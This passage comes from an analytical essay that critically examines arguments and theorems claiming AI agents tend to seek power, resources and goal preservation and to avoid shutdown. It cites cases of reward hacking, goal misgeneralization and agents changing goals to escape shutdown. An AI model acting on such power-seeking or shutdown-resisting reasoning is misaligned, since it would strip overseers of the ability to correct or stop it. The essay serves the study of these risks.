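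Bostrom's strongest claim about goals applies only to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He writes that "an extremely wide range" of final goals would lead such a superintelligence to seek unlimited resources, because advanced technology would make them very easy to obtain. It could launch a single probe that builds copies of itself and spreads through space. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra matter to build defences around the planet and computers to plan with.

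He adds that expansion may take more resources than it is worth to an agent without this technology, and that competition between agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". The first advanced AI systems would share the world with people, companies and other AI systems, so a much narrower range of goals might give them reason to seize everything.

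Restatements of the thesis are often stronger than Bostrom's formal version. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) credit him with the view that some subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal". Bostrom himself uses this phrase in the sentence that introduces the formal version. Omohundro wrote "almost any goal" in *The Basic AI Drives*, in a passage that Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, quotes in its article *Instrumental convergence*. He said "almost all goals" in his talk and wrote "most goals" in 2013. These phrases range in meaning from a majority of goals to nearly all of them, while "a wide range" need not be a majority.

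### A million goals and under 1%

"A wide range" of goals is a varied set, which could be a large or small share of all possible goals. Suppose the answers to 27 yes-or-no questions specify a goal, so that there are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible goals. If acquiring resources would help achieve a million of them, those could include goals about medicine, chess, poetry and paperclips, and most people would call that a wide range. But they would make up only 0.75% of the total, so an agent whose goal was picked at random, with each equally likely, would have a 0.75% chance of getting one of them.

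However, developers don't choose goals at random. If they mostly wanted agents that could run businesses and carry out long research projects, training might produce one of those million goals 90% of the time. Acquiring resources would then serve less than 1% of possible goals but 90% of the agents that people built. A prediction about real systems has to use the probability that training produces such a goal, not the share of possible goals that are like it.

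If there are infinitely many goals, the two groups may be the same size on the cardinality reading. For every kind of product, one possible goal is to make as many as possible and another is to make exactly one. The first goal usually gives an agent more reason to amass resources. But each goal of the first sort can be paired with one of the second, so there are equally many of both.

Arbital offers a more exact version. It takes computer programs of 20 to 1,000 bits that assign a number to each outcome, and keeps those that an agent could compute and plan with in a realistic time. Each remaining program is a utility function U, and the best policy for U is the policy π with the highest expected value, E[U | π]. A class of strategies is instrumentally convergent if it contains the best findable policy for at least 90% of these utility functions. Arbital calls the 90% threshold arbitrary and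 judges informally whether a strategy meets it.

The article describes instrumental convergence as a claim about "most compactly describable goals", which suggests that goals with shorter descriptions should carry more weight. If every program counts equally, short programs carry hardly any weight, because about half of all strings of 20 to 1,000 bits are exactly 1,000 bits long. If the total weight of all programs of a given length halves with each extra bit, as in the earlier example of a mind with limited memory, the shortest programs carry nearly all the weight.

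The choice of weighting can change whether resource acquisition passes Arbital's test. Suppose that acquiring resources is the best policy for 95% of the usable programs of up to 500 bits but only half of the longer ones, and that the same fraction of programs is usable at every length. Resource acquisition passes if short programs get more weight, because the weighted share is then about 95%, but it fails if every program gets equal weight, because the share is then about 50%.

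Neither weighting is obviously connected to how developers train AI systems. Arbital describes instrumental convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agents, not a prediction about what any laboratory will build. It is less consistent about the strength of the claim, referring both to "a majority of cases" and to "the vast majority of possible goals".

### Useful compared with what?

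Arbital also sets a higher standard than Bostrom by requiring that a means beat the alternatives. Bostrom's formal statement only requires that a means increase the agent's chances of achieving its goal. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco meets that requirement if your goal is to get there, but you wouldn't do it if someone else were selling a ticket for $400. So knowing that a means increases an agent's chances isn't enough to predict that the agent will use it.

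Instrumental convergence is easiest to believe in for very broad categories of means. If the only choice is between gathering more resources at some point and never gathering any again, most goals probably favour gathering some. But that option includes earning a single dollar as well as taking over the world. Widening the category increases the share of goals that favour it, but makes favouring it weaker evidence that a goal is dangerous.

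For some goals, the alarming option does seem to be the best one. Arbital gives the example of a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and starts out with no opposition. It could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by absorbing all the matter it could reach, so we should expect whatever strategy it chooses to produce at least that many. Peaceful trade with humans would yield more paperclips than doing nothing, but probably far fewer than 10⁵⁵.

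That argument covers one goal at a time. Arbital's other main examples are making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and building a flourishing civilization across many galaxies. In each case, an agent can achieve more with more resources, so these examples are poor evidence about goals that an agent can finish. The last example also shows that an agent can seek vast resources for a benevolent purpose.

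### Thorstad's three claims

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims, one about what would help an agent and one about what the agent would do. He adds a third, about how far the agent would go, which he thinks the argument for existential risk needs. All three claims use the phrase "a wide range".

| Claim | What "a wide range" covers | Degree of pursuit |
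|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Goals and situations in which certain means would help | None |
| Goal Pursuit | Agents that would probably pursue those means | Any degree |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Agents that would probably pursue those means | Enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded |

Thorstad's own attitude to money shows why the first claim doesn't establish the second. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An agent with several goals may refuse a means that would serve one of them very well.

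The step from pursuing such means to causing catastrophe is larger still. Most people pursue money to some degree, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. According to Thorstad, this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

The argument for existential risk needs a slightly different claim from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though. Thorstad takes that argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose premise is only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. A defender therefore doesn't have to show that a wide range of agents would seek such power, since one powerful enough system might cause the catastrophe. But Carlsmith's "some" refers to systems that people will actually build. Even if a wide range of possible agents could seek catastrophic power, people might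 build none of them. To show that the premise is likely, a defender needs evidence about the process that selects which agents get built.

### Misalignment comes in degrees

One informal argument is meant to supply that evidence. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI systems, and that misaligned systems would probably pursue certain things to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad calls it the argument from misalignment, and objects that its premises require different degrees of misalignment. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and flaws of that size in real systems would not be surprising, but nobody expects such a small flaw to cause a catastrophe.

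Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent cares much less than it should about some forms of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, an achievable amount of progress towards another goal outweighs whatever concern the agent has about disempowerment.

Suppose an agent gains one point per paperclip and loses 10⁵⁰ points if humans lose control of the future. If 10⁵⁵ paperclips are within reach, the gain is 100,000 times the loss. But if the score for paperclips levels off at 10⁴⁹ points, no number of paperclips can make up for the loss. Whether a misaligned agent is dangerous in this way depends on the shape of its goals, which the word "misaligned" doesn't specify.

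Defenders usually support the first premise with two kinds of training failure. In one, the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted. For instance, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In the other, called goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

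Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue to some degree. He replies that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, that none comes close to the misalignment the argument needs, and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects goals to misgeneralize less as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

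The defenders' best answer is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Ngo and colleagues made this point before Thorstad wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its error on the training task, with a bias towards some solutions, such as simple ones. The model doesn't choose its goals. More capable models can do worse at what developers intended because they are better at what the developers specified.

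The versions of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code presumably kept most of the original's moral knowledge, yet they sometimes gave malicious advice. Thorstad himself also points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have little reason to announce its plan, so a polite refusal is weak evidence of good goals.

Ngo and colleagues can also answer the bank robbery example. Suppose an agent values both honesty and money, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. It will look for ways to make money that it considers honest, and some of these will be dishonest by our standard. A more inventive agent will find more of these loopholes. Fairness and respect for the law restrain Thorstad because he understands them much as other people do.

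These answers explain how serious misalignment could survive training, but not how often it will. On that question, the most relevant claim in Ngo and colleagues' paper is that training will tend to produce broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. An agent with such a goal has a reason to survive for much longer than one that wants to fetch a cup of coffee, which needs to survive only until it has done so.

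They suggest that broadly scoped goals may be simpler for a network to represent. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. If training usually favours broadly scoped goals, the number of possible modest goals hardly matters. This is the right kind of claim to support a conclusion about likelihood, but one model following instructions in French is weak evidence for it. A broadly scoped goal of following instructions could also be exactly what developers want.

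Thorstad thinks the weakness of informal arguments like this one has led researchers, most prominently Alexander Turner and colleagues, to try to prove theorems about power-seeking. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow takes a different formal approach, applying decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires.

### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

A separate objection concerns only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping the same final goal. Omohundro argues that an agent will protect its utility function because a future self with a different one would stop pursuing what the agent wants now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reply that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a means required for a goal it has at the time.

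Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a parcel on Friday, and on Thursday it deletes that goal. It has not yet failed to deliver the parcel on Thursday, and when the parcel goes undelivered on Friday, the robot no longer has the goal of delivering it. The objection is only that giving up a goal is not instrumentally irrational, which is consistent with the claim that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

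Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Someone who thinks that delivering parcels is worthwhile could call the robot's decision a bad choice of ends. Defenders of instrumental convergence can't use this criticism, because they want a prediction that holds whatever an agent's ends are.

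The obvious reply is that the robot makes its mistake on Thursday, when it still wants the parcel to arrive but does something that will prevent this. Southan and colleagues respond that an agent normally acts irrationally if it throws away a means it will need, but not if that means is the goal itself, because the failure comes only once the goal has gone. This response is not convincing if an agent is irrational when it neglects a necessary means to a goal it still has, because the robot does that on Thursday, before it loses the goal.

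The disagreement is partly about how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it can make ten a day for three days. It will make 30 if it keeps this goal, but only ten if it gives the goal up after the first day. A machine that judges both futures by its present goal prefers 30 paperclips and will try to keep the goal. One that looks only a day ahead is indifferent, because it expects ten paperclips either way. One that scores each day by whatever goal it will have at the time would prefer to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

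The timing objection doesn't seem to affect the expected utility maximizer that Omohundro describes, because that agent judges the whole future by its present goal. The objection is stronger against a claim about all rational agents, unless having a goal includes judging the future by it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which agents the claim covers and how they make decisions, so a survey of final goals wouldn't settle it.

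Expected utility maximizers can also have good reasons to change their goals. Omohundro mentions an agent that makes itself value retribution so that others will think twice before harming it. Bostrom's example is an agent that adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others will trade with it. Omohundro calls such situations "rare and artificial", but he also describes an agent that accepts law-abiding goals to avoid prison and one that changes its goals to avoid shutdown. Developers can shut down their own systems, so a system in development could face the same choice quite often, even if such situations are rare overall.

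Even if the timing objection succeeded, an agent would still have reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown while it kept its goal. It also might not be safer, since its next goal could be worse.

### Experiments with language models

Experiments can test whether AI systems with different goals pursue the same means. Ngo and colleagues describe two early results. Pan and colleagues (2023) placed language models in text-based social environments and found that the models fine-tuned to maximize reward took the most power-seeking actions. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models, and those trained more on human feedback, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals.

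Both studies used models much weaker than current ones, and neither isolates the effect of having different goals. The games tested what happens when a model pursues reward, and one game's reward can favour power for reasons that don't apply to other goals. The other study measured what models said they wanted, which may differ from what they would do.

A direct test would change only the goal, with the same model and situation, and should include goals for which the means is useless. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring them until it became a goal in its own right. If a model gathered resources even when they couldn't help with its task, instrumental reasoning would not explain the behaviour.

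Any such test covers a finite number of goals. A single clear case can show that some goal leads a model to seek power, but to estimate the share of goals that do, researchers need to draw goals at random from a defined pool. If they drew 60 and the model sought power with every one, they could be 95% confident that it would seek power with at least 95% of the goals in the pool. If it sought power with 30 of the 60, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%, so they couldn't tell whether it would seek power with more than half of the pool.

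These figures would apply only to goals in the pool. Sixty goals that researchers wrote might mostly be variations on maximizing something, in which case a perfect score would be weak evidence about modest goals. A random sample of the tasks users give to AI agents would be a better guide to deployed systems. Even then, the model might not have the task as a final goal and could be completing it for some other reason.

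## Power-seeking theorems: what holds for "most reward functions"

Examples of goals that favour survival or resources can't show that most goals do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead proves that in environments with certain symmetries, "most reward functions" make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. Critics have mainly disputed what "most" means here, and whether the theorems support predictions about real AI systems.

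### An agent at a junction

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts over time. The model has finitely many states and actions. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent receives that number whenever it is in the state. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

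Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ. The optimal value of a state, written V*, is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from that state. A policy is optimal if it achieves this from every state.

Researchers normally fix the reward function R and look for a good policy. Turner and colleagues fix the environment, vary R, and ask which actions are optimal for most versions of R. Their running example has eight states. An agent starts at a junction, where it can shut down permanently, go through a doorway into a room on the left, or go through another doorway into a room on the right. It can't return from either room. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. On the right, the agent can stay in either spot indefinitely. On the left, it can stay only in the lower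 spot, because it has to move back down after each visit to the upper one.

The room on the right therefore offers everything that the room on the left does, plus the option of staying in the upper spot.

### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging a state's optimal value over a probability distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

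POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From the lower spot on the right, the agent can choose the better of two spots. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so this spot has a POWER of 2/3. The lower spot on the left has a lower POWER, about 0.58 when γ is close to 1, because the agent can collect the upper spot's reward only every other step.

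These figures depend on the distribution. If the distribution puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore ask what holds for most distributions, so they have to define "most".

### A vote within each orbit

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions you get by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. With eight states and eight different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members. Probability distributions over reward functions also have orbits, and a single reward function can be treated as a distribution with all its probability on that function.

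Turner and colleagues ask us to imagine the members of an orbit voting on which of two quantities, f₁ or f₂, is larger. Under their Definition 6.5, f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if every orbit satisfies

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

Orbit members for which the two quantities are equal count for neither side. The definition requires only "at least as many", so a tie is enough. Thorstad's restatement uses a strict "more than", although he explains it in words as "at least as many". The strict version would make the theorems false. For example, if all states have the same reward, the orbit has one member, which counts for neither side, so the count is 0 to 0.

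This definition avoids comparing the sizes of infinite sets. There are infinitely many orbits, but the claim has to hold in each of them, and the comparison within each orbit is between finite counts.

Proposition 6.9 applies the definition to a choice between two actions. Suppose that, by swapping pairs of states, we can turn every future available after going left into one available after going right. Suppose also that the agent can't return to the junction and can reach each room only by choosing it. Then, at every discount rate, for most distributions, going right leads to at least as much POWER as going left, and is at least as likely to be optimal.

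The proof swaps the rewards of each state on the left with those of its counterpart on the right. This turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right, and different reward functions stay different after the swap. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

However, the vote can tie. Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so that the orbit has eight members. Each side wins when the reward is in one of its three states, and neither wins when the reward is at the junction or in the shutdown state, so the vote is 3 to 3.

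If one state has a reward of 0 and the others have 1, two placements of the zero favour going right and one favours going left. A zero at either doorway favours the other room. A zero in the lower spot on the left also favours right, because an agent on the left can't avoid that spot. The other five placements favour neither room, including those beyond the right doorway, where an agent can stay in a spot that still has a reward of 1.

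The proposition also implies that if going right offers an extra future that is uniquely best for some reward function, the claim fails when left and right are exchanged. So in at least one orbit, though not necessarily in all of them, more reward functions favor going right than going left.

For most distributions, right has at least as much POWER as left, and for most, left has at least as much as shutdown. It doesn't follow that all three are in that order for most distributions, because the two majorities may not contain the same distributions.

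### Where agents end up

Few environments contain exact copies of whole futures. Theorem 6.13 has a weaker requirement because it sets γ to 1, so only the long-run average reward matters, not the route to it. Each policy eventually produces a recurrent state distribution, the share of time the agent spends in each state. Staying in one spot forever gives one such distribution, and alternating between two spots gives another.

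The theorem compares two sets of these distributions. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and the states they involve don't overlap in certain ways, then for most reward functions the best long-run outcome is at least as likely to be in the larger set as in the smaller one.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state where the agent can remain forever. If there is another such state, at least as many members of each orbit favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. The agent may still pass through an ordinary state, as when a robot pauses in the middle of a room and then moves on. But it can't leave the shutdown state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach.

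Even when there are thousands of alternatives, the corollary guarantees only "at least as many". Turner and colleagues left open whether having a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than having one.

### Six versions of one utility function

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that more swaps can guarantee a stronger tendency. They simplify the game Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

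| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six versions favour survival. Each version that favours the ghost yields two that favour survival, one by swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's and one by swapping it with the apple's. The four versions produced this way are all different, so the versions that favour survival outnumber the others 2 to 1.

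The general result, Theorem 3.6, concerns a decision rule with adjustable parameters, such as the utilities in the table. The rule is n-fold retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new settings are all permitted.
- No two of the permutations ever produce the same setting.

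Each reward function that favours A is then matched with n separate ones in the same orbit that favour B. At least n times as many members of each orbit therefore favour B as favour A, so at most 1/(n + 1) of them favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 and the limit is one third. If n were 999, the limit would be 0.1%.

The result covers many agents that are far from optimal, because the decision rule doesn't have to maximize anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples picks an outcome at random. Another takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. But a rule that always chooses the ghost, whatever its parameters, isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it.

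Another example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game where the player's first move can be down, up, left, right or a jump. An agent that picks the move with the highest reward is four-fold retargetable away from "down", so at least four fifths of the non-tied members of each orbit lead it to choose another move. The same is true of any other single move. A lopsided count is therefore worrying only when the agent must stay alive or gain control to reach the larger set of outcomes.

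Turner and Tadepalli expect useful training methods to be increasingly retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many different tasks. That demand gives developers a reason to build the kind of system the theorem covers, but we can't infer from it which parameter settings they will use.

### One count, several verdicts

The theorems use the cardinality reading, but only within each orbit. If we apply that reading to all utility functions at once, there is no majority, because the set of functions that favour the ghost and the set that favour survival are both infinite and have the same cardinality.

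If "most" refers to a probability measure, the result depends on how that measure weights the reward functions. When swapping states leaves the distribution unchanged, the counts within orbits translate into probabilities. Independent uniform rewards meet this condition, so all six versions in the Pac-Man table are equally likely and the probability of survival is 2/3.

Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their definition gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though people may be more likely to specify some members than others. If the selection process puts 80% of its weight on the two versions that favour the ghost, survival has a probability of only 20%. The theorem still holds, because survival is still best in four of the six versions.

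A large n makes the result harder to overturn. Raising the share of the ghost versions from one third, their share under equal weights, to 80% multiplies it by 2.4. If n were 999, the same factor would raise the share of shutdown-favouring versions from 0.1% to only 0.24%, and reaching 80% would take a factor of 800. But developers who train a system to accept shutdown are trying to increase that share by a very large factor, and how far they succeed is an empirical question.

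Under the genericity reading, by contrast, neither avoiding shutdown nor accepting it is generic, however large n is. In the first row of the Pac-Man table, you can change each utility by any amount less than 2.5 and the ghost will still be the best outcome. The utility functions that strictly favour the ghost therefore form an open set, which is not meager. The same argument works in larger environments, because only finitely many policies matter and the value of each changes continuously with the rewards. In the Pac-Man example, having no exact tie for first place is generic.

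This also means that even if a goal that favours shutdown is rare in its orbit, small errors in the rewards needn't change what the agent does. The theorems therefore don't show that such goals are fragile.

A claim about what is typical of reward functions must hold for nearly all of them, weighted by a measure that has an independent justification. Multiple retargetability can show that a result holds for nearly all reward functions within orbits, but it can't justify the measure. Turner and colleagues say that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They add that we do have prior information, because designers try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

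Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further. He writes that, because most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction". That is a prediction about a single agent, so it requires weighting goals by how likely the selection process is to produce them. Turner and his colleagues are more cautious in their joint paper, where they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

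### When gaining power is a detour

Turner and colleagues give an example in an appendix where the action more likely to be optimal leads to less POWER, so it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In the example, an agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while going north-east leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

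The following layout produces these numbers. Going north takes the agent to a camp, where it can stay forever or walk on to a crossroads. Going north-east takes it straight to the crossroads, and from there it can settle in either of two villages. An agent at the camp can settle in any of three places, and the best of three random rewards averages 3/4. An agent at the crossroads can settle in only two, and the best of two averages 2/3. But the camp is the best of the three places only a third of the time. Otherwise one of the villages is best, and stopping at the camp would just delay the agent.

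The two results differ because POWER is an average over reward functions, while optimality is determined separately for each reward function. Keeping the camp available raises the average, even though most reward functions favour going straight to the crossroads. The claim that most reward functions favour the more powerful state therefore fails in some environments. According to Turner and colleagues, the two measures agree at a fork where each branch leads to a separate set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

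### Goals that fit the training data

The 2021 version of the theorem does not cover how an agent comes to have its goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model part of that process in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. They then consider only the training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

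One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. The agent has never encountered the shutdown state, and it can't get back to any state it visited in training. They argue that because the training data didn't depend on the rewards of these unvisited states, those rewards can be shuffled freely and the goal will remain compatible with training. If an action's expected reward includes later rewards, the agent must also have been unable to reach the shuffled states during training by acting differently. Otherwise a shuffle might give an action it rejected a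 higher expected reward than the one it took.

The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter the recurrent state on its next step and stay there. Staying there is worth ten times the state's reward, so shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

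If this works for n recurrent states, the rule is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that would be 90%.

Two of their modelling choices favour survival. First, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in the earlier paper it keeps receiving that reward forever. Second, rewards can't be negative, so staying active never lowers the agent's total reward. If each active step instead gave a reward of -1 and shutting down gave -1 once, the agent would do better to shut down.

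To get from a share of goals to a probability, they assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This is literally impossible, because multiplying a compatible reward function by any positive number gives another one, so the set has no finite volume over which to spread the probability evenly. Capping rewards at 1 solves this, but the assumption that training is equally likely to pick any of the remaining goals is harder to defend.

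Training algorithms favour some of the goals that fit the data over others. If they favoured a simple goal such as "do what the operators ask", the agent might accept a shutdown request even though it had never received one in training. Developers can also include shutdown requests in the training data. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the shutdown state would no longer be new. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they hope future work will relax or test. They do show that a perfect record in training can't by itself rule out later resistance to shutdown.

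### Dreamland

Thorstad first objects that the theorems are about something weaker than the argument for existential risk needs. That argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which involves seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Avoiding shutdown is much less than that, and POWER in the formal sense is just a good position from which to pursue a goal, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they don't yet understand whether seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

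Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. From each state in Dreamland, the agent can reach any other in one step. Every state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available in either room of the junction example. Proposition 6.9 implies that, in every orbit, going to Dreamland gets at least as many votes as entering either room.

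If real agents would behave like this, developers could easily make them safe. If they wouldn't, presumably a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second view. But anyone who accepts it has given up the assumption that counting states shows what agents will prefer, and the prediction that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that assumption too.

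As in the cube factory problem, the probability depends on what we treat as a separate possibility. Suppose we replace the ghost in the three-outcome Pac-Man example with 98 kinds of dream, making 100 outcomes. If each outcome has an independent random utility, a dream is the best outcome 98% of the time. If all the dreams must have the same utility, that figure falls to one in three.

Another way of dividing the possibilities removes the majority. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices, and the first decides whether it shuts down. After a shutdown it can still register choices, but they have no effect. If utility depends on the final state of the world, survival can lead to many outcomes and shutdown to only one. If utility can depend on the full record of choices, including those that have no effect, then 512 records begin with shutdown and 512 with survival, so neither has a majority.

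A defender could reply that the goals people give AI systems are about the state of the outside world, not about which dream the system has. A system that wants to build cars or cure a disease can't do so in Dreamland, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown. This is a good reply for those goals, but it relies on what the goals are about, as Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments do, and no longer on the number of states. It also doesn't apply to a system whose main goal is to do as its operators ask.

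### Could the values easily have been different?

Thorstad calls his other main objection the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a permutation that swaps pairs of states. He imagines an agent in the junction example who values shutdown at 3, each spot on the left at 2, each spot on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one of the spots on the right gives an agent who goes right. But the original agent acts on its own values, and it's unclear why the swapped values should matter.

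They would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values. Thorstad thinks this is often false, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions make helping the best option, but that doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing and his capacity for moral learning didn't assign his values at random, and he expects that training on reasonable, if imperfect, data wouldn't assign a superintelligent system's values at random either.

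That comparison assumes that the system learns values roughly as people do, which defenders may well deny. They can also point out that retargetability is a real property of a system. If changing the rewards changes how a system behaves, mistakes in the rewards can change its behavior too.

How much the theorems would then add depends on how often developers fail to give a system the values they intended. Suppose they want it to rank shutdown on request above 999 other outcomes. They succeed 95% of the time, and in the remaining cases the ranking is shuffled at random. The system then avoids shutdown in 99.9% of the failures, or about 5% of all cases. If only half of the shuffles favoured survival, it would avoid shutdown in 2.5% of all cases. The share of shuffles that favour survival can therefore double the estimate, but reducing the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% would cut it by a factor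 of 50, and the theorems about orbits don't provide a failure rate.

A random shuffle of rewards is also not a very realistic model of failure. The tomato-watering agent that put a bucket over its head was rewarded for the wrong measurement, whereas a shuffle attaches the right rewards to the wrong states. Some realistic errors might favour survival more strongly than a shuffle would, and others less.

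In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls the underlying problem designer neutrality. The theorems include almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so he thinks they show at most that designers have to exercise some judgment. He accepts that choosing the right reward function may be difficult, but says this must be argued for. Turner and colleagues also say it may be difficult, but their theorems don't establish that it is.

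### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has come to criticize how people use his theorems. In a footnote to their paper, he and Tadepalli already warned that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals only loosely. In reinforcement learning, rewards determine how the training algorithm adjusts the network. The resulting network needn't have reward as its goal, or try to maximize it in new situations. So even if we knew how likely developers were to choose each reward function, we wouldn't know how likely the trained agent was to have each goal. Krakovna and Kramar partly avoid this problem by counting the goals an agent might learn.

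Turner now says that the 2021 paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's goal, and that the 2022 paper does so to a lesser extent. He has joked that he is an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he wrote two papers on them. He also now thinks he was wrong to defend optimal policies as a guide to realistic agents.

An example in the appendix to the 2021 paper shows how POWER can be misleading about agents that learn by trial and error. An agent has an astronomically large number of actions and can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half lead to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right because it can choose among three outcomes. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare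 actions, so in practice it can reach only one outcome on the right, compared with two on the left.

Turner has not retracted the mathematics, and he still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with a utility function of their own. Such an agent might avoid shutdown for the reason the Pac-Man table suggests, but we can't say how likely that is without knowing how training gives agents their utility functions.

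## Agents with random desires: Gallow's and Tarsney's results

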